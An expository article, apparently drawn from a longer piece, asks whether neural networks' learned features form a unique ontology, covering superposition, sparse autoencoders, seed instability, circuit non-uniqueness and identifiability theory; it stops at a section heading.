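# Whether a neural network's learned features correspond to a unique underlying ontology

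## What would it mean for a network's features to match the structure of the world?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Programmers design the training procedure, but the procedure sets the numbers (the weights) that govern those steps, so even the people who build a network do not know in advance how it will do its task. Interpretability researchers try to find out by examining the network's internal workings. They have found that many networks encode recognisable properties of their inputs, such as curves, dog snouts or the colour red, which they call features. An ontology, loosely, is an inventory of what exists and what kinds of things there are. The question is whether the features that networks learn correspond to a single underlying ontology that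 any good learner would find, or whether they depend on the particular network, its training data and the people who label its parts.

### Activations, directions and superposition

A neural network consists of layers of neurons. For a given input, each neuron produces one number, called its activation. The activations of a layer form a list of numbers, or vector, which is the network's representation of the input at that layer. If the layer has two neurons, the vector is a point on a plane. In a large language model, it is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions.

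Some directions in a network's activation space correspond to particular properties. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a furriness direction. If the activation vector extends far along this direction, the network is representing the input as strongly involving fur. To measure how far it extends, one projects the vector onto the direction, which means multiplying the two entry by entry and adding the results. Treating features as directions is an approximation. Some language models, for instance, represent the days of the week as a circle.

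In the simplest arrangement, each feature would have its own neuron. Some neurons do work this way, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) cites a neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. It also reports a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

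The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network encodes more features than it has dimensions by giving them slightly overlapping directions. An n-dimensional space fits at most n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions *nearly* at right angles can grow exponentially with n. Because the directions overlap, a strong reading along one produces faint false readings along others. If most features are absent from most inputs, though, overlapping features are rarely present together, and the network can filter out the faint readings. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in a toy network that had to fit five features into two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the trained network represented only the two most important ones, at right angles. At 80 per cent sparsity (each feature absent four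 times out of five), it represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it represented all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through a case with three features in two dimensions. If the features are fur, scales and feathers, they can have the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which lie 120 degrees apart. The activation for a picture of an animal is the sum of the directions of the animal's features, each multiplied by that feature's strength. We read a feature back by projecting the activation onto the feature's direction and replacing any negative result with zero, an operation called a ReLU.

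| The animal has | Activation | Projections (fur, scales, feathers) | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| fur at strength 2 | (2, 0) | 2, −1, −1 | 2, 0, 0 |
| scales at strength 2 | (−1, 1.73) | −1, 2, −1 | 0, 2, 0 |
| fur and scales, each at 1 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| all three, each at 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

If an animal has only one of the three properties, that property can be recovered perfectly. If it has two, each can be recovered only at half strength. An animal with all three is indistinguishable from an empty picture.

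Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that it is still a hypothesis that large language models work this way. Polysemantic neurons do not prove it. If two features are at right angles, each on its own neuron, rotating both by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features. Shi and colleagues note that the directions still do not overlap and the network has lost no information.

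### How a sparse autoencoder extracts features

The table starts from known directions. A researcher who opens up a trained network has only the activations and must work back to the directions. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small additional network that rewrites each activation vector x as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a direction in the dictionary, or SAE feature, each f is the strength with which it is present, and b is a constant offset. An encoder computes the strengths from x with weighted sums and a ReLU, so that no strength is negative. A decoder then multiplies each direction by its strength and adds everything up. Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary together so as to make the following quantity small, on average, over a very large number of activation vectors:

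(squared error of the reconstruction) + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The squared error penalizes inaccuracy, and the sum of strengths, multiplied by a weight λ that the researcher chooses, penalizes explanations that use more of the dictionary.

Accuracy alone would not single out the dictionary of fur, scales and feathers, because a dictionary with the four entries right, up, left and down can also rebuild every point on the plane. The animal with scales at strength 2 has the activation (−1, 1.73). The coverings dictionary rebuilds it with one entry at strength 2, while the compass dictionary needs "left" at 1 and "up" at 1.73, a total of 2.73, so the penalty is lower for the coverings dictionary. For a pangolin, which has both hair and scales, the penalty is lower for the compass dictionary. With each covering at strength 1, the coverings dictionary totals 2, while the compass dictionary needs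 only "right" at 0.5 and "up" at 0.87, a total of 1.37. The features an SAE finds therefore depend on which properties occur together in the data and on the researcher's preference for sparse explanations.

The method does find things that people can recognise. Bricken and colleagues applied it to a layer of 512 neurons in a one-layer language model, using 8 billion activation vectors. They trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 entries and studied one with 4,096 in detail. They argued that its typical entry was interpretable and that several entries were specific causal units that matched no single neuron. *Scaling Monosemanticity* studied a larger language model, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. It compared a random set of SAE features with their best-matching neurons and found almost no resemblance in meaning. However, two SAEs trained on the same activations can end up with different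 dictionaries, which is one reason to ask whether there is a correct one.

### Features in the network and features of the input

A "feature" can be a property of an animal or of a picture of one, such as fur, but the literature also uses the word for whatever inside the network encodes that property. According to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), it may refer to a neuron, a direction, a dictionary entry or a node in a circuit (a subnetwork that produces some behaviour), and this ambiguity reflects real disagreement about the right level of analysis. Some papers distinguish these senses carefully. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) calls a pattern in the input a feature, its direction the feature vector and its strength the feature activation.

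Philosophers of mind have long distinguished the vehicle of a representation, which is the thing inside the system that does the representing, from its content, which is what it represents. On a map, a line of ink is the vehicle and the road is the content. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay by a philosopher, recommends this distinction to interpretability researchers.

A researcher can find a vehicle and still be wrong about its content. Suppose that projections onto some direction are large for every dog in a set of test pictures. The direction may encode dogs or fluffy things, and telling the two apart requires a picture of a hairless dog or a fluffy slipper. Barez and colleagues raise the related worry that labeling a feature a "borzoi detector" may be a subjective choice, and that more than one account of the mechanism can fit the same causal evidence.

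The definition of a feature can prejudge whether different networks learn the same ones. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions. The first counts any function of the input, which seems wrong because it makes "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat". The second counts only properties that humans understand, which excludes anything a protein-folding network might discover about chemistry before chemists do. They tentatively preferred the third, which defines a feature as a property to which any sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. This is a reasonable choice for studying superposition but a bad one for comparing what different networks learn, because it makes agreement between them part of the definition. A more neutral usage takes a feature to be any property of the input that a network encodes internally, and an SAE feature to be a dictionary entry, which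 may or may not correspond to such a property.

### Two senses of "ontology"

In philosophy, ontology is the study of what exists and its most general features and relations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Ontology* distinguishes this from the study of ontological commitment, which concerns what must exist for a person's beliefs to be true. Someone who accepts that 7 is less than 8 may be committed to the existence of numbers, but this does not establish that numbers exist.

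Computer scientists borrowed the word "ontology" for a more modest use. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontology and Information Systems*, an ontology in their sense records what a program assumes to exist in some domain for some computational purpose, and its designers need not care whether the categories are real or human constructs. Two programs can have different ontologies of drugs without either being mistaken. One that warns of dangerous drug interactions may have few concepts of drug chemistry, while one that helps chemists to synthesise drugs may have no concept of an interaction.

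Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, mostly use "ontology" as computer scientists do, to mean the objects, properties and categories a system uses to describe its world. In an early example, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. The agent's classical physics explains temperature by the movement of atoms. When the agent adopts quantum physics, where atoms are not clearly defined objects, it is no longer obvious what the goal requires. One could try to translate the goal from the old ontology into the new one. De Blanc tested this on an agent in a corridor that it believes has four positions but actually has five. A computer search for the best translation matched the ends of the two corridors, but it divided the middle position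 of the five-position corridor almost equally between the two middle positions of the four-position one.

An ontology in this modest sense belongs to a system, which can replace it with another without any change in the world. The philosopher's question is about the world. A network's features match the structure of the world if the network's ontology, in the modest sense, agrees with the answer to the philosopher's question.

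### Four claims

Someone who announces that a network has found the real structure of its subject may mean any of four things:

- Uniqueness: the trained network has one correct set of features.
- Determination: the training data and the training objective fix that set, so that repeating the training gives the same features.
- Sharing: networks trained separately, on different data and for different tasks, have the same features.
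- Correspondence: the features that networks share are the divisions of the world itself.

Suppose a network that sorts photographs of animals into mammals, birds and lizards encodes fur, feathers and scales, and no other description of its activations is correct. Retrained on the same photographs from different random starting weights, it might instead encode outer ears, beaks and sprawling legs. Both versions sort every photograph correctly, because in this collection fur and outer ears occur only together, as do feathers and beaks, and scales and sprawling legs. Uniqueness holds because each version has one correct set of features, but determination fails because the training left open which set the network would learn.

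Suppose instead that every training run on these photographs produces features for fur, feathers and scales, so determination holds. Another laboratory trains networks to separate nocturnal animals from those active by day, and every run produces a feature for eye size and none for feathers. Determination holds there too, but sharing fails because the two laboratories' networks learn different features.

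Finally, suppose all laboratories arrive at the same features, whatever photographs and tasks they use. One shared feature might detect blurred backgrounds. Wildlife photographers use long lenses, which blur whatever lies behind the animal, so the blur would help a network locate the animal in almost any collection. The feature would reflect a habit of photography, even though every network had learned it. A feature for streamlined bodies with fins, which groups dolphins with sharks, is a harder case. A biologist who classifies by descent would call the grouping superficial, but an engineer who studies swimming would not. Whether the networks have found the world's own division depends on whether the world has only one, and comparing networks can't settle that.

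Correspondence also requires that the features be about the world. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) sets three conditions for calling activations a representation: they carry information, the network uses that information, and they can misrepresent. Even so, the link from activations to things in the world remains open to doubt. This is a practical concern for language models because a model might represent causal facts about real things or merely how words occur together, as *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) points out.

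The claim that different models share features is easily confused with the claim that those features correspond to the structure of the world. Bricken and colleagues asked whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. They took no side, but added that similar features turn up in different models, which suggested to them that features have some existence beyond the individual model. This similarity is evidence that models share features, but correspondence to the world needs a further argument. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis makes both claims, holding that networks trained on different data and tasks are converging on one statistical model of reality.

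If a network's features match the structure of the world, human concepts should fit many of them, because people know the same world. If they don't match, a feature may have no single human counterpart, and researchers would have to translate between the network's ontology and their own. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) treats this translation between an AI system's model of the world and a human one as the core difficulty in eliciting the knowledge such systems contain.

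## Does a trained network have one correct set of features?

If a trained network has one correct set of features, a researcher's dictionary is correct to the extent that it matches that set. Lewis Smith (2024), in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, traced this view to two assumptions that researchers often make without stating them. One is the strong linear representation hypothesis, which holds that all or nearly all the features a network uses are directions in its activation space. The weak version claims this only for some or many features. The other assumption is monosemanticity, which holds that each direction has a single meaning that people can understand in isolation. Together they imply that a long enough list of directions would describe the network's entire computation. Some safety proposals depend on this because they call for researchers to list every feature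 in a model and check that none is dangerous.

Smith, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind, accepts the weak hypothesis but argues that finding many meaningful directions does not establish the strong one. It is unclear which concepts would count as simple. "Dog" could be one concept or a bundle of breeds, and "greyhound" could be its own concept or a variation on "dog". Some quantities in a computation also have no counterpart in its input. A program that repeats a step ten times counts the repetitions, and a network might do something similar, but nobody could interpret the counter just by looking at the inputs that raise it.

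Other knowledge may not correspond to any direction. The chess program AlphaZero may choose one move over another because a long search through possible continuations gave it a better result, and the reason need not appear anywhere in the program as a separate item. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, Smith calls such knowledge tacit. On this view, some knowledge must be tacit, or explanation would never end. If a player chooses a move by consulting a mental chessboard, something still has to choose the move on the mental board.

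The chess example shows only that tacit knowledge is possible, since AlphaZero's search is a separate procedure that calls its network. A defender of uniqueness could also give up monosemanticity and accept that the correct list includes counters and other entries people find obscure. But uniqueness still requires that the list exist, and SAEs offer a way to look for it. If a network has one correct set of directions, SAEs of different sizes and from different training runs should keep finding those directions.

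### Larger and smaller dictionaries

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether SAE features are canonical, meaning unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no entry breaks down into smaller ones). To test completeness, they developed a technique called stitching. They took two SAEs for the same layer of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, with dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 entries, and added entries from the larger dictionary to the smaller one. If an added entry duplicates something the smaller dictionary already covers, the reconstruction includes it twice and gets worse. If the reconstruction improves, the entry carries information the smaller dictionary lacked.

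The entries that helped were mostly those with no similar entry in the smaller dictionary. Leask and colleagues compared entries by cosine similarity, which is 1 for directions that coincide and 0 for directions at right angles. They counted an entry as new if its similarity to every entry in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7. There were 657 new entries, including one for the phrase "make sure". On text where that entry was active, the smaller SAE's average error was 3.29, compared with 2.70 elsewhere. The larger SAE's error rose by only half as much on that text.

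An incomplete dictionary is compatible with a unique list of features, since it could be part of the correct list. Merged entries are a more serious problem. Some entries in the larger dictionaries each resembled several entries in a smaller one. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with a network that encodes three colours and three shapes. Six entries are enough to describe any coloured shape, but a larger dictionary can lower the sparsity penalty by giving each of the nine combinations its own entry. Suppose that every dictionary direction has length 1 and that the directions for blue and square are at right angles. For a blue square with each property at strength 1, the six-entry dictionary has a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. The activation has length √2, so a single "blue square" entry can reconstruct it at strength 1.41, which gives a penalty of 1.41. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activation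 exactly, but the nine-entry dictionary, which has no entry for blue alone, has the lower penalty.

To test whether real dictionaries contain such compounds, they trained a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 directions of an existing SAE instead of on a network's activations. It rewrote each direction as a sum of an average of about four entries from a dictionary of 2,304. The entry for Albert Einstein broke down into science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. The entry for the Android operating system broke down into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. A language model that saw only descriptions of the pieces picked the right entry from five candidates 73 per cent of the time.

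The pieces resembled the entries of an ordinary SAE of similar size, which suggests that large dictionaries partly recombine the contents of small ones. But the meta-SAE explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions, so the pieces may not capture much of what distinguishes the Einstein entry from others. Leask and colleagues concluded that no dictionary size yields a canonical list and that researchers should choose a size to suit the task.

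Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, are more optimistic. They assume that a network's representations are sparse sums of a fixed set of directions, which they call atoms. They prove that, given sufficiently varied inputs, no dictionary can describe the representations exactly with fewer entries per input than the atoms do, and any smaller dictionary must use at least twice as many entries for some inputs. They compare this to inventing a vocabulary. Someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day might coin the word "sidewalktree", but would then need another word, "nosidewalk", to describe a tree on its own. Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" work better. On this theory, compounds result from dictionaries that are too small or too sparse, and they should break up as dictionaries grow.

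Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, which turn a passage of text into a single vector. They used SAEs with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries. About 70 per cent of the directions in the 4,096-entry dictionaries had a match in every larger dictionary. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59 per cent of their directions. The median for principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variation, was 1 per cent.

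They also found that some lost features came back. In medium-sized dictionaries, the entry for words beginning with "a" detected them less reliably because narrower entries, such as those for "ab" and "ap", took over some of the words. It improved again in the largest dictionaries. The dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use as many entries per input as the largest ones, so it may have come from allowing too few entries per input.

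This is good evidence that dictionaries of different sizes have a common core. But the theorem assumes that atoms exist, and it does not establish unique directions when concepts form a hierarchy. Every greyhound is a dog, so a network never has to represent a greyhound that is not a dog. Suppose that the activation for a greyhound is the dog direction plus the greyhound direction. We could rebuild it just as well from twice the dog direction plus a new greyhound direction, equal to the old one minus the dog direction:

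dog + greyhound = 2 × dog + (greyhound − dog)

Each entry is active on the same pictures as before, but the greyhound entry now points in a different direction. Peng and colleagues recognise this and treat the two descriptions as equivalent. In such cases, we can use their theory to determine when a feature is present, but not which direction is correct.

### Retraining the dictionary

A simpler test keeps the dictionary size constant and changes only the random seed, which determines an SAE's starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) paired the entries of two SAEs one to one so that the paired directions were as similar as possible overall. They counted a pair as shared if it had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both the decoder directions and the encoder weights that detect the feature. Two SAEs with 131,000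 entries trained on Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, shared only 30 per cent of their entries. Two SAEs with 32,768 entries trained on the much smaller Pythia 160M shared 42 per cent. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the entries in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the others.

Many of the unshared entries were easy to interpret. One dictionary had an entry for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its assigned partner in the other dictionary responded to short fragments of longer words, often in languages other than English. A feature can therefore have a clear meaning and still not appear in another run.

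How much the dictionaries disagree depends on the settings. Overlap fell as dictionaries grew and rose with longer training. It was also higher for SAEs that penalize the sum of strengths than for TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the strongest entries for each input. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), five training runs of a dictionary with only 15 entries agreed on 93.3 per cent of the entries. Barez and colleagues add that frequent features with clear meanings tend to recur, while rare ones vary. They recommend that researchers report stability across seeds alongside reconstruction error.

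Researchers can also increase agreement by changing the training method. In standard SAEs, the encoder and decoder can vary independently, a source of instability that *Aligned Training* (2026) addresses. The paper also reports that the apparent stability of another design, the archetypal SAE, came from giving every run the same starting point. Runs that start alike may end alike even if the network has no correct decomposition, so agreement is informative only when the runs could have disagreed.

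Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the SAE's training objective, which has many local optima, or solutions that no small adjustment can improve. Different starting weights lead to different optima. A defender of uniqueness could therefore argue that a single best dictionary exists but training usually misses it. Paulo and Belrose concluded instead that an SAE's features are a useful way of dividing up activation space, not a universal list of what the model uses.

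### What the dictionaries have in common

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, examined which entries fail to recur. They trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 entries each on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated the probability that a new run would contain a direction similar to each entry. The average was about 0.75, well above Paulo and Belrose's figures, but the network, dictionary size and criterion for a match were all different. Most entries recurred either in nearly every run or in almost none.

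Removing stable entries did much more damage to both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions than removing unstable ones, which barely affected the reconstruction and only slightly impaired the predictions. Because unstable entries are active less often, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four of them for every stable entry to make the comparison fair. Unstable entries also tended to respond to superficial patterns. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of their automatically generated descriptions, compared with 11 per cent for stable entries.

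Even so, the unstable entries were not just noise, because they were concentrated in a similar subspace in each run. A subspace is a part of activation space with fewer dimensions than the whole, as a tabletop is a two-dimensional subspace of a room. Two people could describe positions on the same tabletop using different directions, one using north and east and the other northeast and northwest. SAEs may similarly learn different directions within a subspace that the network does use. However, by one measure this subspace has about 60 per cent as many dimensions as the whole space, so we learn little about any particular feature in it from its recurrence.

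Even features with similar directions may affect a network's output differently. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this on two image-processing networks, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li subtracted one sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature from a layer's activations (an ablation), ran the remaining layers and recorded how the output changed. Li then did the same with the feature's partner from an SAE trained with a different seed. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first. Across three settings with 2,560 pairs each, the pass rate ranged from 12 to 70 per cent. No pairs passed in two controls, one with random directions in the second SAE and the other with shuffled partners.

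Li also gives a formula for the difference between the two ablations at the layer itself, before the later layers have acted on it. As a fraction of the squared size of the first ablation, the squared difference is

1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the cosine similarity of the two directions, ρ is the similarity of their patterns of activity across inputs, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. Suppose that two features are always active together and equally strongly, so that ρ and r are both 1. If their directions have a similarity of 0.7, the result is 1 + 1 − 1.4 = 0.6, far above the limit of 0.25. They would need a similarity of at least 0.875 to pass. This calculation at the layer predicted the result of the output test wrongly for at most 1.3 per cent of the matched pairs in any setting on the first set of test images. The threshold of 0.7 that is common in studies of seeds is therefore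 lenient. Two features can meet it without being interchangeable in an experiment.

### Circuits and algorithms

Interpretability researchers usually want to know what features a network has and how it combines them. Requiring an explanation to cover both might rule out all but the correct features. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested this on networks small enough to search extensively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which equals 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

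Researchers sometimes first find a circuit that reproduces a network's behaviour by itself, then interpret its neurons. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. On average, each circuit could be interpreted as a system of logic gates in 535.8 ways, all consistent with the activations. Even one neuron can have several interpretations. Suppose its activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 0.9 when both are. The neuron computes OR if "on" means above 0.3, and AND if it means above 0.7.

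Researchers can also start with an algorithm and search for it in the network. The usual test is an interchange intervention. They run the network on two inputs, copy the activations that supposedly encode a step of the algorithm from one run to the other, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms for XOR. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that not both are. The other checks whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways to map them onto the network's neurons.

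As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Preferring simpler interpretations did not narrow them to one. The number fell when a network had to compute several functions at once, so large models that must do many things with limited resources might allow fewer explanations. Size alone does not guarantee a single explanation, since a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers.

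The answer also depends on which mappings between a network and an algorithm are allowed. In the theory of causal abstraction, a network implements an algorithm if some mapping links the network's activations to the algorithm's variables, so that interventions on one have the same effects as interventions on the other. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated, under fairly weak assumptions any network that performs a task implements any algorithm for it. A key assumption is that different inputs always produce different activations. A complicated enough mapping can then, in effect, recover the input from the activations and calculate whatever the algorithm requires, even if the network never calculates it.

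Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice. They tested language models on sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other, where the model has to supply the recipient's name. The proposed algorithm works out the order of the names and chooses accordingly. With a flexible, non-linear mapping, the algorithm reached 100 per cent accuracy on interchange interventions in models with random weights, which cannot do the task. With a linear mapping, accuracy rose during training roughly in line with the model's performance. But the flexible mapping did badly on names outside its training data, so tests on new cases can expose some false explanations.

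One response is to allow only linear mappings, but this assumes that the network encodes the relevant variables linearly, which is part of what we want to find out. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) offers some support for the restriction, reporting no known case of a pretrained large language model encoding a causal variable non-linearly. But *Parasite Features* (2026) found that linear mappings can also mislead, by combining causally unrelated features to imitate a variable that the network does not use. In one experiment, such a mapping made it seem that the gender of a sentence's subject controlled whether the verb was singular or plural. Stricter mappings that allow only rotations avoid some of these errors but fail to find meaningful representations in harder tasks.

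Current evidence does not support a unique list of individual features, or a unique circuit for each behaviour. It better supports claims about an equivalence class, a set of descriptions that the evidence cannot distinguish. Two dictionaries may identify the same subspace but disagree about every direction within it, and ablating either of two matched features sometimes has nearly the same effect. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) accepts that several mappings can link the same network to the same algorithm, and examines which interpretations are equivalent. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different entities but make identical predictions. Rival accounts of a network, however, may make different predictions. If two circuits involve different neurons, damaging a neuron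 in only one of them may show which circuit the network relies on.

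## Do the training data and objective fix what a network represents?

Two sparse autoencoders can find different features in the same network. Retraining the network may also change its activations, and therefore its features. Whether the training data and objective determine a network's representations is a problem of identifiability, which statisticians studied long before deep learning.

Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, call a statistical model identifiable if different settings of its parameters always produce different distributions of data. A coin with an unknown probability of heads is identifiable, because anyone who tosses it often enough can estimate that probability. This changes if a computer program simulates the coin by drawing a number from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and standard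 deviation σ, and reporting heads if the number is positive. The probability of heads then depends only on the ratio μ/σ, so no number of tosses can distinguish a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2 from a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 4. Enough tosses still let us estimate the ratio, so the parameters are identifiable up to an equivalence class, which here contains every pair with the same ratio.

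The number the program draws is a latent variable, an unobserved quantity included in a model to explain the observations. If a network's features correspond to the latent variables behind its data, we need to know when the data determine those variables.

### Rotating two factors

Suppose that animals differ in two latent variables, hair length s₁ and leg length s₂. Both are Gaussian, they are independent of each other, and we measure each as a deviation from the average in units that make its variance 1. We can describe the same animals with two other variables:

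u = (s₁ + s₂)/√2  v = (s₂ − s₁)/√2

On a graph of hair length against leg length, this rotates the axes by 45 degrees. An animal one unit above average in both has u = 1.41 and v = 0. Each new variable has a variance of (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. Jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent, so u and v are independent too. The same result follows from the probability density, which is proportional to exp(−(s₁² + s₂²)/2), because u² + v² equals s₁² + s₂². A world where hair and leg length vary independently therefore contains the same animals, in the same proportions, as a world where u and v do, so nobody could tell which world they were in from the animals' measurements.

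The ambiguity disappears if the variables are not Gaussian. If hair and leg length are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the animals fill a square on the graph. The variable u reaches its maximum of 1.41 only at one corner, where v has to be 0, so u and v are no longer independent. A sum of independent variables is generally closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves, so independent component analysis (ICA) selects the combinations of measurements that are furthest from Gaussian. If the measurements are linear mixtures of the latent variables, ICA recovers those variables up to their order, sign and scale.

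Pixels are nonlinear mixtures of features such as hair and legs, and for nonlinear mixtures the problem returns in a worse form. Hyvärinen and colleagues explain it with a construction Georges Darmois published in the 1950s. Take people's heights and weights, which are strongly related, and replace each person's weight with their weight percentile among people of the same height. The percentile is evenly spread at every height, so it is independent of height. Height and weight-for-height now look like two independent factors, but swapping the roles of height and weight gives a different pair that also looks independent. Hyvärinen and Pajunen generalised the construction in 1999. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls it absurd that, if independence is the only criterion, any observed variable can count as one of the underlying components.

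*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves a related result about disentanglement, which means giving each underlying factor its own coordinate in a representation. For any two or more independent latent variables with a probability density, there are infinitely many ways to transform them so that every new variable depends on every old one but the joint distribution stays the same. For example, one can convert each variable into a Gaussian, rotate, and convert back. A representation that disentangles the old variables entangles the new ones, and a method that uses only the observations cannot determine which set of variables generated the data.

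Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 networks, using six disentanglement methods on seven sets of images with known factors. The random seed and the settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they found no reliable way to pick out the good runs without labels for the true factors. Success is still possible. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that the theorem ignores whatever structure real data have, and that some training methods may naturally favour the right solution. But a method that succeeds must rely on some such bias as well as on the data.

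Observing the same factors under changing conditions can supply the missing information. Suppose the variance of hair length rises to 4 in winter while the variance of leg length stays at 1. The covariance of u and v becomes (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5, so u and v are independent only in summer, while hair length and leg length are independent in both seasons. Hyvärinen and colleagues review proofs that extend this idea to nonlinear mixtures, given enough variation between seasons, countries, experimental subjects or other known conditions. Time series can help similarly, because independent factors must be independent across different moments as well as at the same moment.

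### What a language model's predictions determine

A language model learns from more than raw observations, because each stretch of text in its training data comes with the token (a word or part of a word) that followed it. In its last layer the model represents the text so far, x, as a vector f(x). It also has a vector g(y) for every possible next token y. It gives each token the score f(x)·g(y), calculated in the same way as a projection, and converts the scores into probabilities:

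p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / (sum of exp(f(x)·g(y′)) over all tokens y′)

Only the scores affect the predictions, and many pairs of f and g give the same scores. If we multiply every f(x) by an invertible matrix A and every g(y) by the inverse of A's transpose, written A⁻ᵀ, the two changes cancel:

(Af)·(A⁻ᵀg) = fᵀAᵀA⁻ᵀg = f·g

Let A have rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), so that A⁻ᵀ has rows (1, 0) and (−1, 1). Two networks with a vocabulary of three tokens could then represent "The dog began to" as follows:

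| | First network | Second network | Score in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| f("The dog began to") | (2, 1) | (3, 1) | |
| g("bark") | (1, 0) | (1, −1) | 2 |
| g("run") | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| g("moo") | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |

Both networks give "bark" a probability of 67 per cent, "run" 24 per cent and "moo" 9 per cent, but the vectors for "bark" and "run" are at right angles in the first network and 135 degrees apart in the second. The predictions therefore do not determine the angles between vectors or their cosine similarities.

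Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that under one further condition, two such networks can differ only in this way. If their representations are the same size and they always make the same predictions, a single invertible matrix converts one network's last-layer representations into the other's. The proof compares tokens in pairs. The sum in the denominator cancels in the ratio of two tokens' probabilities, so the logarithm of the ratio is the difference between their scores. In the example, the logarithm is 2 for "bark" against "moo" and 1 for "run" against "moo". If the second network represents the text as an unknown vector (a, b), its token vectors give two equations, a − b = 2 and b = 1, whose only solution is (3, 1). The token vectors are the same for every text, so the same matrix converts every representation.

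The further condition, called diversity, requires enough tokens with sufficiently varied vectors. A representation with M dimensions requires M independent equations and therefore at least M + 1 tokens. If the vocabulary contained only "bark" and "moo", the single equation a − b = 2 would allow (3, 1), (4, 2) and infinitely many other vectors. Language models easily have enough tokens. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000, far more than its representations have dimensions.

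This property, called linear identifiability, fixes a good deal about features. If projecting onto some direction in one network measures how French a text is, every equivalent network has a direction that gives the same measurement. Multiplying by a matrix also keeps parallel lines parallel, so if the step from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest" in one network, it is in every equivalent network too. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) shows that, under suitable conditions, each of several such regularities holds either in all networks with the same predictions or in none. Its theorem does not require the diversity condition and allows representations of different sizes, but it relates only the parts of the representations that affect the predictions. None of these results selects a particular set of directions as the network's features,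 since an arbitrary matrix can mix them.

### Networks with nearly the same performance

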